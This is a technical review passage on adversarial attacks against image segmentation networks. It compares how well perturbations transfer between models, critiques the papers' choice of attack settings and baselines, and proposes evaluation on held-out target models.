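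$$L = \frac{1-\gamma}{HW}\sum_{i \in P_T} L_i + \frac{\gamma}{HW}\sum_{j \in P_F} L_j$$

A γ below one half gives more weight to the pixels that the model still classifies correctly. CosPGD replaces this split between correctly classified and misclassified pixels with a continuous weight for each pixel. RP-PGD combines strategies based on image regions and on class prototypes, which are typical feature vectors for each class.

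According to the titles of the papers that introduced them, SegPGD is for "evaluating and boosting segmentation robustness", CosPGD is a "white-box adversarial attack", and RP-PGD is also meant to boost robustness. All three are strong attacks for testing a model or training it to resist them. Weak transfer is therefore not a failure at their intended purpose, although it does count against them as baselines in a black-box comparison.

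Their weights may even tie the perturbation more closely to the source. SegPGD uses the source's predictions to choose which pixels to emphasize, but a target may still be labelling quite different pixels correctly. The budget adds to the problem because it limits how far each pixel value can move, and each can have only one final value. To make the source mislabel the last few pixels it still gets right, an attack may have to undo changes that were misleading the target. This would explain RP-PGD's position in the table, but Park and colleagues did not measure it.

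### Overfitting to the source

Gu and colleagues examined how transfer changes as an attack takes more steps. They borrowed the term "overfitting" from model training, where it means fitting the training examples so closely that performance on new ones suffers. A perturbation overfits if further steps make it less effective on other models.

The first experiments used image classifiers and 10,000 ImageNet images. Perturbations computed on VGG16 and ResNet-50 transferred better over the first steps, then worse, and transferred poorly by about 100 steps. The decline was steeper for ResNet-50. Transfer attacks on classifiers commonly take 10 or 20 steps, which was close to the best number.

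Segmentation models behaved differently:

| Source model | Effect of more steps on transfer |
|---|---|
| FCN, VGG16 | improves up to 1,000 steps, no decline at 10,000 |
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | worsens after about 5 steps |
| PSPNet, ResNet-101 | worsens early in the same way |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | worsens early in the same way |

The number of parameters can't explain the difference, because VGG16 has far more than ResNet-50. An attacker watching the source model also wouldn't notice when to stop, because its mIoU was so low throughout that Gu and colleagues left it out of their plots.

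Jia and colleagues' results can be used to check the early decline. Their models have exactly the same clean scores as those of Gu and colleagues, so they are probably the same networks, and the perturbation budgets are nearly equal. Jia and colleagues used 20 steps, while Gu and colleagues report the best result for ResNet sources, which came after 5 steps. On PSPNet with ResNet-101, perturbations from DeepLabV3 with ResNet-50 leave an mIoU of 22.01% after 5 steps and 32.49% after 20, which is consistent with overfitting. But perturbations from PSPNet with ResNet-50 leave 37.06% after 5 steps and 36.91% after 20, so the decline isn't visible for this pair. Jia and colleagues used smaller steps, which may delay it.

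Gu and colleagues suggest that perturbations overfit quickly to ResNet-based segmentation models because of the loss. A classifier's loss comes from one label, while a segmentation model's is an average over every pixel. They assume that the averaged gradient follows the source model more accurately, so the perturbation adapts to that model's own features within a few steps.

The idea that averaging the loss over pixels causes overfitting to the source model is an assumption, and the paper's own results show that it can't be the whole explanation. FCN with VGG16 has the same averaged loss, yet its perturbations don't overfit. The encoder seems to determine whether overfitting occurs, perhaps because of the skip connections in ResNets, while averaging may make it happen sooner. A direct test would keep the source model fixed and compute the loss on a random 1% of the pixels at each step. If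 averaging speeds up overfitting, transfer should start to worsen later than with the full loss.

### What dynamic scaling changed

Attacks made on FCN still did not transfer fully after thousands of steps, even though they had not overfitted to that model. Gu and colleagues attributed the remaining gap to differences in scale between networks, which their random resizing addresses.

They call this resizing dynamic scaling and draw each step's factor from the range 1 − λ to 1 + λ. Setting λ to 0.1 already improved transfer from PSPNet to FCN considerably. Transfer kept improving up to 0.5, the value they adopted, and then levelled off.

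Dynamic scaling also removed the early peak in transferability. Perturbations computed on PSPNet with ResNet-50 transferred well from about 200 steps and kept improving up to 10,000. The mIoU of the target, PSPNet with ResNet-101, fell from 37.06% after 5 steps without scaling to 16.10% after 1,000 steps with it. The source's mIoU also fell, from 5.09% to 2.07%, so an attack can do well on both models. For ResNet sources, however, this comparison combines the effect of resizing with that of extra steps.

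Other random transformations also help, so scale may matter less than Gu and colleagues thought. BSR, which did badly on the source in Liang and Pun's comparison, cuts the image into blocks, shuffles them and rotates them. It was developed for classifiers, where a shuffled picture of a dog is still labelled "dog". In segmentation, the labels have to move with the blocks, or the attack compares each pixel with the label of another part of the image. Once Liang and Pun moved the labels too, BSR's result fell from 38.62% to 3.90% on the source and from 43.40% to 9.66% on one target, DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-101. SegPGD's result on the same target was 34.25%.

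BSR does not use resizing, so other kinds of variation can also keep a perturbation from depending too closely on the source model. Some of BSR's advantage over SegPGD may come from momentum, which all the transformation attacks use.

### Features and context

FSPGD does not use the source's output. Park and colleagues argue that conventional attacks transfer badly because they target each pixel's prediction and don't disrupt the relationships between objects that segmentation relies on. For example, a network produces similar features for all the wheels in a photograph of several bicycles. Under PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD, these features stay similar in the target, which still labels the wheels correctly.

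FSPGD therefore attacks features from a layer in the middle of the encoder. Let f(i) be the feature vector at position i for the clean image, f′(i) the one for the perturbed image, and cos the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The attack reduces two quantities:

$$L_{ex} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \cos\big(f(i), f'(i)\big), \qquad L_{in} = \frac{1}{2K}\sum_{(p,q) \in M} \cos\big(f'(p), f'(q)\big)$$

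L_ex compares each of the N positions in the perturbed image with the same position in the clean image. L_in compares pairs of positions within the perturbed image. The set M contains the K pairs whose features have a cosine similarity above 0.5 in the clean image, so they probably show similar objects. At step t of T, the attack minimises a weighted sum of the two losses, with weight t/T on L_ex and 1 − t/T on L_in. It therefore shifts gradually from making similar objects look different from one another to making every position look different from its clean version.

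Park and colleagues also tested the parts separately. L_ex is effective alone, but L_in, which targets relationships between objects, is weak. Adding L_in to L_ex helps only with the changing weights, not with constant, equal ones. Most of FSPGD's advantage may therefore come from attacking middle-layer features at all, which is a simpler explanation than theirs. They found that attacks on early layers, which capture mostly texture, and on late layers, which are more specific to one model, transfer less well.

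The similarity maps of the bicycle wheels don't establish that FSPGD transfers because it targets relationships between features. Any attack that makes the target mislabel the wheels probably changes their features, whatever its objective. FSPGD is also the only attack in the maps that transfers well. Maps for DI-FGSM or NI-FGSM would show whether attacks that transfer without targeting relationships also disrupt the similarity.

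Song and colleagues argue that a segmentation model can use an object's surroundings to correct the effect of a perturbation. For example, recognising a rider can help a model identify the motorcycle underneath. They give "feature fixation", which is close to what Gu and colleagues call overfitting, as a second cause of poor transfer. Heatmaps of the regions that influence each model's output show that different networks rely on different parts of the same image.

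SegTrans makes five copies of the image at each step. It divides each copy into 16 cells, keeps a random rectangle in every cell and blacks out the rest. The source model then segments fragments with little context. The content of the fragments matters, since an attack guided by a completely black image lowered mIoU by only 2.76 points, about as much as random noise.

Song and colleagues also found that the attack reduced mIoU considerably more when they removed the background from their test images. This fits their explanation based on context, but cut-out objects are also unlike the networks' training images, and that alone might make the networks easier to mislead.

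A second difficulty is the size of the perturbations. Song and colleagues report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) for every attack, which for pixel values between 0 and 1 is

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{1}{\text{mean squared change}}$$

Some of the transfer advantage that Song and colleagues attribute to context may come from SegTrans making larger changes to the image. Both SegTrans and PGD may change a pixel value by up to 8 steps of 1/255. On VOC, with FCN as the source, SegTrans has a PSNR of 30.58, which corresponds to a typical change of about 7.5 steps, while PGD has a PSNR of 37.65, or about 3.3 steps. MI-FGSM, which also transfers better than PGD, makes typical changes of about 6.2 steps. Size can't explain all the differences in transfer, because EBAD makes changes as small as PGD's and transfers about as well as MI-FGSM.

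The existing evidence only partly separates the explanations. Overfitting to the source has the best support, because Gu and colleagues observed the decline directly when they varied the number of steps, and because many unrelated sources of variety reduce it. Dynamic scaling and BSR with aligned labels attack only the output, yet both transfer well to networks with a different encoder, so Park and colleagues' conclusion that such attacks can't transfer effectively is too strong. The tests that support the context explanation changed other things at the same time. A better experiment would combine each loss (on the output or on features) with each kind of variety (none, resizing or masking), scale all perturbations to the same average size, and use the same source and targets throughout.

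### What white-box results are good for

For some questions, the model that supplies the gradients is the right one to test. Suppose a developer wants to know how badly a network could fail on any image within the budget. Let m(x + δ) be its mIoU on the images x with perturbations δ. The worst case is the smallest value that any permitted perturbation can produce, and an attack A finds one such set of perturbations, δ_A:

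$$m_{worst} = \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} m(x+\delta) \;\le\; m(x+\delta_A)$$

The mIoU measured under an attack is an upper limit on the model's worst-case mIoU, and a stronger attack lowers that limit. A white-box attack usually gives the lowest limit because it uses the model's own gradients. If it reduces mIoU to 2%, the model is vulnerable to someone who has its weights. If mIoU stays at 60%, the model may be robust or the attack may be weak.

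Halmosi and colleagues found that white-box attacks can give very different results on the same model. One DeepLabV3 model for Cityscapes scored 37.19 under one version of an attack and 1.69 under another. A researcher who had run only the first version might have called the model fairly robust.

Croce and colleagues built the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) for this reason. It combines three white-box attacks with complementary strengths, two aimed at pixel accuracy and one at mIoU. Unlike AutoAttack, a standard ensemble for classifiers, SEA has no black-box attack. AutoAttack includes one to catch gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless without making the model robust. Croce and colleagues left a black-box attack for segmentation to future work, and argue that gradient masking is typically not a problem in models trained on adversarial images.

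A white-box attack on a model has missed the worst case if perturbations transferred from another network harm that model more, as they do in most columns of Song and colleagues' VOC grid.

White-box attacks are also fairer for comparing the robustness of many models. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports 6,139 evaluations of segmentation and object detection models, covering adversarial attacks and changes in the type of image, and finds that accuracy has improved faster than reliability. If a benchmark like this computed every perturbation on one ResNet, other ResNets would tend to look less robust than Transformers merely because they resemble the source. Attacking each model with its own gradients avoids this bias.

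In a transfer study, a low score on the source mainly shows that the attack works as intended. BSR's 38.62% on the source was a sign of a problem, which turned out to be the misplaced labels. DAG's 65.82% in Park and colleagues' table is a similar sign. DAG is supposed to run until the source labels no pixel correctly, but here the source kept most of its mIoU, which suggests that 20 steps were too few or the settings were unsuitable. The transfer results in that table are therefore weak evidence of how DAG performs when it runs as designed.

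TI-FGSM is another doubtful case, because PSPNet with ResNet-50 scored 18.28% under the attack in Park and colleagues' experiments and 4.89% in Jia and colleagues'. But a low source score doesn't rule out every problem, since PGD produced one in both sets of experiments and its transfer results still differed by almost 18 points.

### Mistaking failed transfer for robustness

It is a mistake to call a model robust because perturbations computed on another model don't affect it. The mIoU under transferred perturbations is an upper limit on the model's worst-case mIoU, but this limit is often too high to be useful. In Park and colleagues' VOC results, PSPNet with ResNet-101 had an mIoU of 63.80% under RP-PGD perturbations computed on PSPNet with ResNet-50. When they computed RP-PGD on the ResNet-101 network itself, its mIoU was 0.82%. For DeepLabV3 with ResNet-101, the two figures are 69.96%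 and 0.68%.

Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, report a similar gap for models that compare two aerial or satellite images of the same place and label the land cover before and after wherever it has changed. Perturbations transferred directly from one model to another were considerably weaker than white-box attacks. Someone who tested only the transferred perturbations would therefore overestimate the models' robustness.

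The same caution applies to models trained to resist attacks. Gu and colleagues tested a PSPNet with ResNet-50 that had been trained on adversarial images. Its mIoU was 73.46% on clean images and 64.41% under their strongest transferred attack. The score under attack is much better than an ordinary PSPNet's and probably reflects some real robustness, but only an attack on the trained model itself could show how much.

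A failed transfer doesn't show that a model is safe from other transfer attacks. Perturbations transferred poorly in the first experiments on segmentation, but later attacks that used dynamic scaling transferred well between common convolutional networks.

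## How knowledge of the target enters the experiment

Researchers may compute every perturbation without the target but still have used it to choose the attack's settings, such as the number of steps or the layer whose features the attack disturbs. If they try several values on the target and keep the one that lowers its mIoU most, they have used the target's output, which the attacker cannot access under many threat models. The final score then applies to an attacker who can test settings on the target beforehand.

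Tuning an attack on the target model resembles tuning a model on its test set. Developers normally choose a model's settings on validation images and measure its accuracy on separate test images, because a model picked for its test score tends to do worse on new images. A transfer experiment needs this separation for models as well as images. If researchers tune an attack on the target network, testing it on new images doesn't show how well it works on networks they didn't use for tuning.

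### The number of steps

Gu and colleagues point out that overfitting makes the number of steps hard to choose without access to the target. They describe the usual 10 or 20 steps for classifiers as an empirical choice.

In their comparison, they chose the number of steps from plots of the targets' mIoU. They ran the fixed-size baseline for the number of steps that worked best for each kind of source, but always ran their own method, dynamic scaling, for 1,000 steps, even though it did better with a different number.

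This choice favours the baseline, because an attacker who couldn't see the targets would probably have used the customary 20 steps instead of the tuned 5. Going by Jia and colleagues' results, that would have made the baseline about 10 points weaker on attacks transferred from DeepLabV3 with ResNet-50 to PSPNet with ResNet-101. For that pair, dynamic scaling leads the tuned baseline by about 10 points, and might have led an untuned one by about 20.

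Their choice of resizing range could have favoured their own method. They compared ranges by computing adversarial images on PSPNet with ResNet-50 and measuring the mIoU of FCN with VGG16 on those images. The same pair appears in the main results. The effect is probably small, because transfer hardly changed beyond the range they chose. Dynamic scaling beats the baseline by 24 points on that pair on VOC, and by 21 points when the target is PSPNet with ResNet-101, which the published comparison of ranges doesn't include.

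### Thresholds and layers in FSPGD

Park and colleagues had to choose a similarity threshold, a way of weighting their two losses and a layer of the encoder. They picked the threshold and layers that gave the lowest average mIoU on VOC. They used the same models as in their main VOC comparison, where attacks from four source models with ResNet encoders were each tested on two other ResNet networks and FCN with VGG16.

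Averaged over the 12 pairs of source and target, the chosen threshold of 0.5 gives an mIoU of 17.6%, barely better than the 17.9% at 0.71. A threshold of 0 gives 31.6%. Park and colleagues write that FSPGD outperforms attacks on the output at every threshold, but at a threshold of 0 one of their baselines, DI-FGSM, does better in 4 of the 12 pairs.

The choice of layer matters more. The table gives the mIoU in percent for three of the 12 layers tested, using DeepLabV3 with ResNet-101 as the source. The last row gives the lowest mIoU that any of seven other attacks reached on each network.

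| Layer, and what would select it | Source | PSPNet, ResNet-50 | DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | FCN, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4_2, lowest source score | 1.49 | 63.18 | 62.93 | 40.99 |
| 3_5, lowest score on FCN | 3.46 | 17.33 | 17.68 | 19.85 |
| 3_10, lowest average over the targets | 3.28 | 11.42 | 13.45 | 21.49 |
| Best of seven other attacks | 2.73 | 34.87 | 34.11 | 35.62 |

Someone who chose the layer by its score on the source would pick the worst of the 12 for every ResNet target and for FCN. Choosing it by its score on FCN alone would lose 4 to 6 points on the two ResNet-50 targets.

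We can use the same figures to test roughly whether FSPGD's lead depends on tuning. If Park and colleagues had chosen the layer using only the two ResNet-50 networks, they would still have picked 3_10. FCN's mIoU under FSPGD would be 21.49%, compared with 35.62% under the best competing attack. If they had chosen the layer using only FCN, FSPGD would still lead by more than 16 points on both ResNet-50 networks. Choosing the layer on the target therefore can't explain most of FSPGD's lead. This check doesn't cover the threshold and the loss weighting, which they chose with results from all the targets available.

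Claims of smaller improvements are less secure. Park and colleagues introduced loss weights that change after fixed weights had helped with one source model and hurt with another. With PSPNet with ResNet-50 as the source, the changing weights improve on the simpler loss L_ex by 2.6 points on PSPNet with ResNet-101, 1.3 on DeepLabV3 with ResNet-101 and 0.3 on FCN. Trying several weightings on the same target models could produce some of these gains by chance.

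### SegTrans and its comparison target

Song and colleagues assume that the attacker has no information about the target, but they tested the settings of SegTrans on DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-101, using VOC. They tried 1 to 256 grid cells, regions with sides of 8 to 96 pixels, 1 to 50 masked copies per step and 1 to 50 attack steps. Their defaults are 16 cells, 32-pixel sides, 5 copies and 10 steps. The default number of cells, region size and number of steps gave the best results in these tests, and 5 copies came within 1 point of the result for 10 copies.

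DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-101 is also one of the two targets in their comparison of SegTrans with other attacks. Three of the 12 comparisons use the same sources, target and dataset as the tests of the settings. The table shows SegTrans's average lead over EBAD, by their account its strongest competitor, for each group of three comparisons.

| Target | Dataset | Used in the tests of settings | Mean lead over EBAD, points of mIoU |
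|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+, ResNet-101 | VOC | target and dataset | 13.3 |
| DeepLabV3+, ResNet-101 | Cityscapes | target design only | 4.4 |
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | VOC | dataset only | 5.9 |
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | Cityscapes | neither | 10.5 |

SegTrans leads EBAD by 13.3 points where Song and colleagues tested the settings and by 6.9 on average in the other nine comparisons. Tuning on the target could explain this gap, but the groups also differ in how hard the target is to attack, and the lead is large again in the last row, where both the target and the dataset are new. SegTrans wins all nine of the other comparisons, so its advantage seems real. The average lead of 8.55 points that Song and colleagues report probably overstates it somewhat for a target on which they had not tested the settings.

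### How large the bias can be

The drop in mIoU that setting k causes on target j has three parts:

$$d_{kj} = q_k + t_{kj} + e_{kj}$$

Here q_k is the setting's average effect over the kinds of target an attacker might face, t_kj is how much better or worse the setting works on this target than on average, and e_kj is measurement error from the choice of images and the attack's randomness. Picking the setting with the largest drop favours settings with a high q_k, but also those whose t_kj and e_kj happen to be high, and neither of these carries over to another target.

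Suppose 20 settings are equally good on average, and the sum of the other two parts varies independently between settings, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best setting appears 1.87 × 2 = 3.7 points better than average. On a new target, it has no advantage. With 5 settings the apparent advantage is 2.3 points, and with 100 it is 5.0. Researchers who tune their own attack over 20 settings this way and run an equally good competitor once at its defaults should expect their attack to score 3.7 points higher.

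The actual bias may be smaller, because researchers usually run all settings on the same images, and an easy set of images helps every setting. If three quarters of the variance is shared in this way, the part that affects the choice has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the bias falls to 1.9 points. Chance also matters less when one setting is clearly better than the rest, as with the layers in FSPGD.

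Testing on more images reduces measurement error, but slowly. *Backpropagation Path Search On Adversarial Transferability* (2023) compares different routes for passing the gradient back through a classifier, and found that 200 to 300 images were usually enough to tell apart two routes whose success rates differed by 5 points. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so a difference of 1 point would take about 25 times as many images, or at least 5,000. VOC has 1,449 validation images, although this estimate may not carry over to segmentation because mIoU behaves differently from a classifier's success rate.

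Even an unlimited number of images would not remove t_kj. This limits leave-one-out validation, which *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) uses for classifiers. The researchers ran each baseline for 100 steps and chose the number of steps for each image from the results on the other images. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) explains that attacks peak at different steps, so using the same number for all of them could put some at a disadvantage. No image influences its own number of steps, but the scores used to choose that number still come from the target. The method therefore makes comparisons between attacks fairer, but it does not show what an attacker could achieve without results from the target.

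Tuning on the target is sometimes the right choice. *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm* (2020) proposes a defence and tests it against attacks tuned for the greatest possible transfer. A defence that holds against tuned attacks should also hold against the same attacks with worse settings, so the tuning makes the paper's claim more cautious. The same tuning would make the claim less cautious in a paper that proposes an attack.

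### Choosing settings without the target

An attacker with several models can treat some of them as stand-ins for the target and choose the settings that transfer best among them. Most threat models already allow the access this requires.

Predicting transfer from the source alone would take less work. *A Unified Approach* offers one possible predictor, the interaction between parts of a perturbation, which is how much two parts achieve together beyond what they achieve separately. The attacker can compute it on the source. For classifiers, the researchers found that perturbations with less interaction transfer better. Penalising interaction raised the success rate from 37.6% to 63.0% with DenseNet-201 as the source and Inception-v4 as the target. These results don't show that an attacker can use the measure to choose between settings of a segmentation attack. The measure also takes a lot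 of computation for large images, so the researchers computed it on a grid of 16 by 16 cells rather than on pixels.

Suya and colleagues call for better ways to select the most promising adversarial examples using the attacker's own models. They also argue that researchers should compare attacks at equal running time rather than equal numbers of steps, because attackers care about success within a given time. An attacker can measure running time without access to the target.

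An attack can also include contact with the target as an explicit step. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023) selects a source for each target after sending it a few preliminary queries. The resulting success rates apply only to attackers who can send those queries.

### A procedure with held-out targets

A held-out target is one that nobody consults while choosing the attack's settings. An evaluation built around such targets could go as follows:

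1. Before running any attack, divide the models into sources, validation targets and held-out targets. For example, the source could be PSPNet with ResNet-50, the validation targets DeepLabV3 with ResNet-101 and FCN with VGG16, and the held-out targets SegFormer and a network with a MobileNet encoder.
2. Keep encoder families together, so that no held-out target has a close relative among the sources or validation targets. *How to choose your best allies* applies a similar rule to its sources: when the target is a small CoaT-Lite network, it excludes every other CoaT-Lite. On average, this leaves 45 of 48 models.
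3. List the settings to try for every attack, including the baselines, and give each attack the same computing time for tuning.
4. Choose each attack's settings by its average result on the validation targets, using images that won't appear in the final test.
5. Freeze the settings and the code, then run each attack on the held-out targets.
6. Report the result for every held-out target, along with all the settings tried and their validation scores.

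If a poor result in step 5 leads the researchers to change the attack, the held-out targets become validation targets, and the next version must be tested on new ones. The same happens more slowly across a field when every group tests on the same few networks. A new attack may build on ideas that researchers kept because they worked on PSPNet and DeepLabV3.

Success on held-out targets doesn't guarantee success on every other network. In an experiment with handwritten digits, *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) measured how well perturbations from one convolutional network transferred to 100 other convolutional networks and to 100 random forests, which are classifiers made of many decision trees. Transfer to the networks did not predict transfer to the forests, and the paper concludes that transfer to one set of targets can't predict transfer to an unknown model. This may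 be too pessimistic for segmentation, where encoders differ less from one another than convolutional networks differ from random forests. It is still a reason to choose held-out targets that resemble the systems the claim covers.

### Costs and the case for defaults

The extra computation is feasible for small images. On a machine with two A100 GPUs, Song and colleagues' implementation of SegTrans processed 1.93 VOC images per second, which is about 12 minutes for the whole validation set. At the speeds they report, trying 20 settings for each of the nine attacks in their comparison would take about 36 hours per source, and longer if the settings used more steps. Finding enough different networks trained on the same classes may be harder. Researchers who follow the procedure may also report weaker results than competitors who tuned on their targets, so they have little incentive to adopt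 it alone.

One could argue that attacks don't need tuning because default settings usually work well enough. *RobustBlack* (2024), an evaluation of black-box attacks against defended classifiers, keeps most settings at the values in the published code. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses 10 steps as the common setting for untargeted attacks. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* (2020) notes that tuning the settings for each situation might improve its results. Fixed settings can understate an attack's strength, but they prevent a new search on the target. The defaults could still reflect an earlier search if the attack's developers chose them on the same networks that later evaluators use.

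Some defaults also fail on a new task. Attacks on classifiers often take 20 steps, but *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (2019) raises this to 100 for attacks on object detectors. A comparison of 20, 100 and 500 steps on the detectors showed no overfitting in any attack. The number of steps was again chosen using the target models, but the paper's main conclusion doesn't depend on it, because its own attack did better with 20 steps than the baselines did with 500.

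A default layer for FSPGD can fail even between closely related encoders. The best layer was 3_2 in ResNet-50 and 3_10 in ResNet-101. When Park and colleagues used 3_2 in a DeepLabV3 source with ResNet-101, the PSPNet target with ResNet-50 kept an mIoU of 33.69%, compared with 11.42% when they used 3_10. FSPGD lost nearly all of its lead over DI-FGSM on that target. The best layer in each encoder lies near the middle of the third stage, which has 6 blocks in ResNet-50 and 23 in ResNet-101. Attacking the middle of that stage might therefore work across encoders where a fixed layer number doesn't, but two ResNets are too few to establish this.

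## Comparing attacks on equal terms

Three groups ran almost the same experiment on VOC and got very different results. Each used a plain iterative attack on DeepLabV3 with ResNet-50 to compute perturbations, then tested them on a DeepLab network with ResNet-101.

| | Gu and colleagues | He and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's segmentation head | DeepLabV3 | DeepLabV3+ | DeepLabV3 |
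| Clean mIoU | 80.55 | 77.9 | 82.88 |
| Attacked mIoU | 22.58 | 42.32 | 56.35 |
| Relative drop | 72% | 46% | 32% |
| Budget | 0.03 (7.65/255) | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| Attack steps | 5 | 10 | 20 |

Gu and colleagues call such attacks easy to transfer, while He and colleagues write that PGD does not transfer well, although their target model lost nearly half of its clean mIoU.

Scores from different papers are therefore a poor basis for ranking attacks, even when the networks have the same names. With PSPNet with ResNet-50 as the source and DeepLabV3 with ResNet-101 as the target, dynamic scaling leaves an mIoU of 18.57% in Gu and colleagues' tests, and FSPGD leaves 16.84% in Park and colleagues'. The plain attack left 38.98% in the first set of tests and 59.41% in the second, so dynamic scaling reduced the remaining mIoU by 52% and FSPGD by 72%. These reductions aren't fairly comparable either,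 because Gu and colleagues chose the best number of steps for their plain attack, while Park and colleagues used 20 steps throughout. Park and colleagues did not include dynamic scaling among their baselines, and only a test of both attacks on the same networks could show which is stronger.

### Where the difference comes from

The highest and lowest attacked mIoU differ by 34 points. Earlier comparisons give a rough idea of why, though they involve slightly different pairs. On what are probably the same networks, an attack from DeepLabV3 with ResNet-50 on PSPNet with ResNet-101 was about 10 points weaker after 20 steps than after 5. Results from Park and colleagues and from Jia and colleagues differed by 18 points when both ran PGD with the same budget, step size and number of steps on networks with the same names. If these two effects are additive, they account for about 28 of the 34 points.

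The second effect is more troubling because the settings papers usually report do not explain it. Two networks called "PSPNet with ResNet-101" can differ in training images, crop size, training schedule and pretrained encoder weights. Such differences do not show up in clean mIoU, where the two targets were less than a point apart, at 79.11% and 78.39%.

DeepLabV3+ is DeepLabV3 with an added module that sharpens object boundaries. This difference is unlikely to explain much of He and colleagues' result, since replacing the head changed the attacked mIoU by only a point or two when the source and target had different encoders.

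Two groups that report different scores could find out whether the networks or the code cause the disagreement by each running their own attack code on both groups' networks. This takes four runs and no new training. If the scores change with the networks, the training contributes to the disagreement, and if they change with the code, the implementations of the attack or of the mIoU differ.

### DAG as a baseline

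The two papers that use DAG as a baseline report very different results for it, even on the source model. For DeepLabV3 with ResNet-50, the mIoU under DAG is 12.68% in He and colleagues' experiments and 66.78% in Park and colleagues'.

In each round, DAG pushes the pixels that the source still labels correctly towards wrong labels. If A is the set of these pixels, l a pixel's true label, l′ the wrong one, and f the source's score for a class before conversion to a probability, He and colleagues give the update as

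$$r = \sum_{u \in A} \big( \nabla_x f_{l'}(x,u) - \nabla_x f_{l}(x,u) \big)$$

The formula fixes the direction, but whoever writes the code must choose how far to move in each round, how to pick the wrong labels, when to stop, and how to impose a perturbation budget.

The number of rounds can't explain the disagreement. Park and colleagues ran 20 rounds and He and colleagues ran only 10, yet the 10-round version did far more damage to the source model.

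Park and colleagues' other DAG results also suggest that something went wrong. The table shows relative drops calculated from their VOC scores when the source model is PSPNet with ResNet-50.

| Network | DAG | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 (source) | 18% | 90% |
| PSPNet, ResNet-101 | 20% | 30% |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 | 20% | 28% |
| FCN, VGG16 | 35% | 24% |

An attack that follows the source's gradients should harm the source more than any other network, as PGD does, but this version of DAG harmed the source least. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, DAG's tiny perturbations hardly affected targets with a different encoder. Here the perturbations resemble a general disturbance that makes every network somewhat worse, though the scores don't show why.

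A group that reimplements an attack can guard against this by first reproducing a published result on the original network with the original settings, and only then changing the budget or the number of steps. Reporting the source score of every baseline, as Park and colleagues do, lets readers spot a failure that the authors missed.

Weak or missing baselines are common in image classification too. Wang and colleagues benchmarked more than 100 transfer attacks on classifiers, using common settings within each category. VMI-FGSM, which adjusts each gradient using gradients at nearby points, had an average success rate of 52.7%. Of the 21 later attacks in the same category, 10 scored lower. Wang and colleagues attribute such cases to unfair comparisons in the original papers, which left out relevant baselines.

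### Equal budgets, unequal noise

Two attacks with the same budget can still differ greatly in how much they change the image overall, and their PSNR reveals this. The root-mean-square (RMS) change r, in levels of an 8-bit image (one level is 1/255 of the range), follows from the PSNR:

$$r = 255 \times 10^{-\text{PSNR}/20}$$

A higher PSNR means less noise, and halving r adds about 6 decibels (dB). If every pixel value moves by the full 8 levels, r is 8 and the PSNR is 30.1 dB, the lowest value possible under a budget of 8/255.

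Song and colleagues' SegTrans images, at about 30.6 dB, are close to this limit, while their PGD images are at about 37.7 dB. With RMS changes of 7.5 and 3.3 levels, SegTrans's mean squared change is about five times PGD's. (The conversion is approximate if a paper averages PSNR over images.)

PGD uses less of its budget because a pixel's gradient can change sign from one step to the next, so the value moves up and then back down. As a simple model, suppose each value is equally likely to go up or down at every step. Ten steps of 1 level then give an RMS change of √10, or about 3.2, levels. Momentum makes successive steps move in the same direction more often, which pushes more values towards the limit.

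Step size also matters. In the same model, with clipping at the budget, Park and colleagues' 20 steps of 2 levels give an RMS change of about 5.2 levels, and Gu and colleagues' 5 steps of 2.55 levels give about 4.9. Real gradients are not random, but the similarity suggests that the amount of noise is not the main reason for the gap between their results.

PSNR treats a given amount of noise the same wherever it falls. People notice noise more in a clear sky than in foliage, and the structural similarity index (SSIM) takes this into account. It compares small windows of the two images and averages the results. For a window with means μ and μ′, variances σ² and σ′², and covariance c between the clean and perturbed pixel values,

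$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu\mu' + C_1)(2c + C_2)}{(\mu^2 + \mu'^2 + C_1)(\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 + C_2)}$$

The constants C₁ and C₂ keep the fraction stable when the other terms are small. For pixel values between 0 and 1, they are usually 0.0001 and 0.0009. Identical windows score 1.

If the noise has an average of zero, a variance of s² and no correlation with the image, the formula reduces to

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\sigma^2 + C_2}{2\sigma^2 + s^2 + C_2}$$

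| Window | PSNR-equivalent noise of 3.3 levels | PSNR-equivalent noise of 7.5 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, σ = 0 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Textured, σ = 0.2 | 0.998 | 0.989 |

The larger noise almost halves the SSIM of a flat window but barely affects that of a textured one. An attack can therefore improve its SSIM by moving noise into textured areas, without reducing the total. Reporting total noise alongside SSIM makes this visible.

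### Matching the noise

The simplest way to equalise noise is to multiply the larger perturbation by a constant. Multiplying SegTrans's perturbations by 0.44 would give them the same RMS change as PGD's. This puts SegTrans at a disadvantage, because it would have produced a different perturbation if it had been run with the smaller limit.

A fairer method is to run each attack with several budgets, measure the RMS change each time, and plot the target's mIoU against that change. The evaluator can then compare the curves where their RMS changes overlap. SegTrans uses about 94% of its budget. If that share stayed the same, a budget of about 3.5/255 would match PGD's RMS change at 8/255. The evaluator could also run PGD with larger steps to see how much it gains from using more of its budget.

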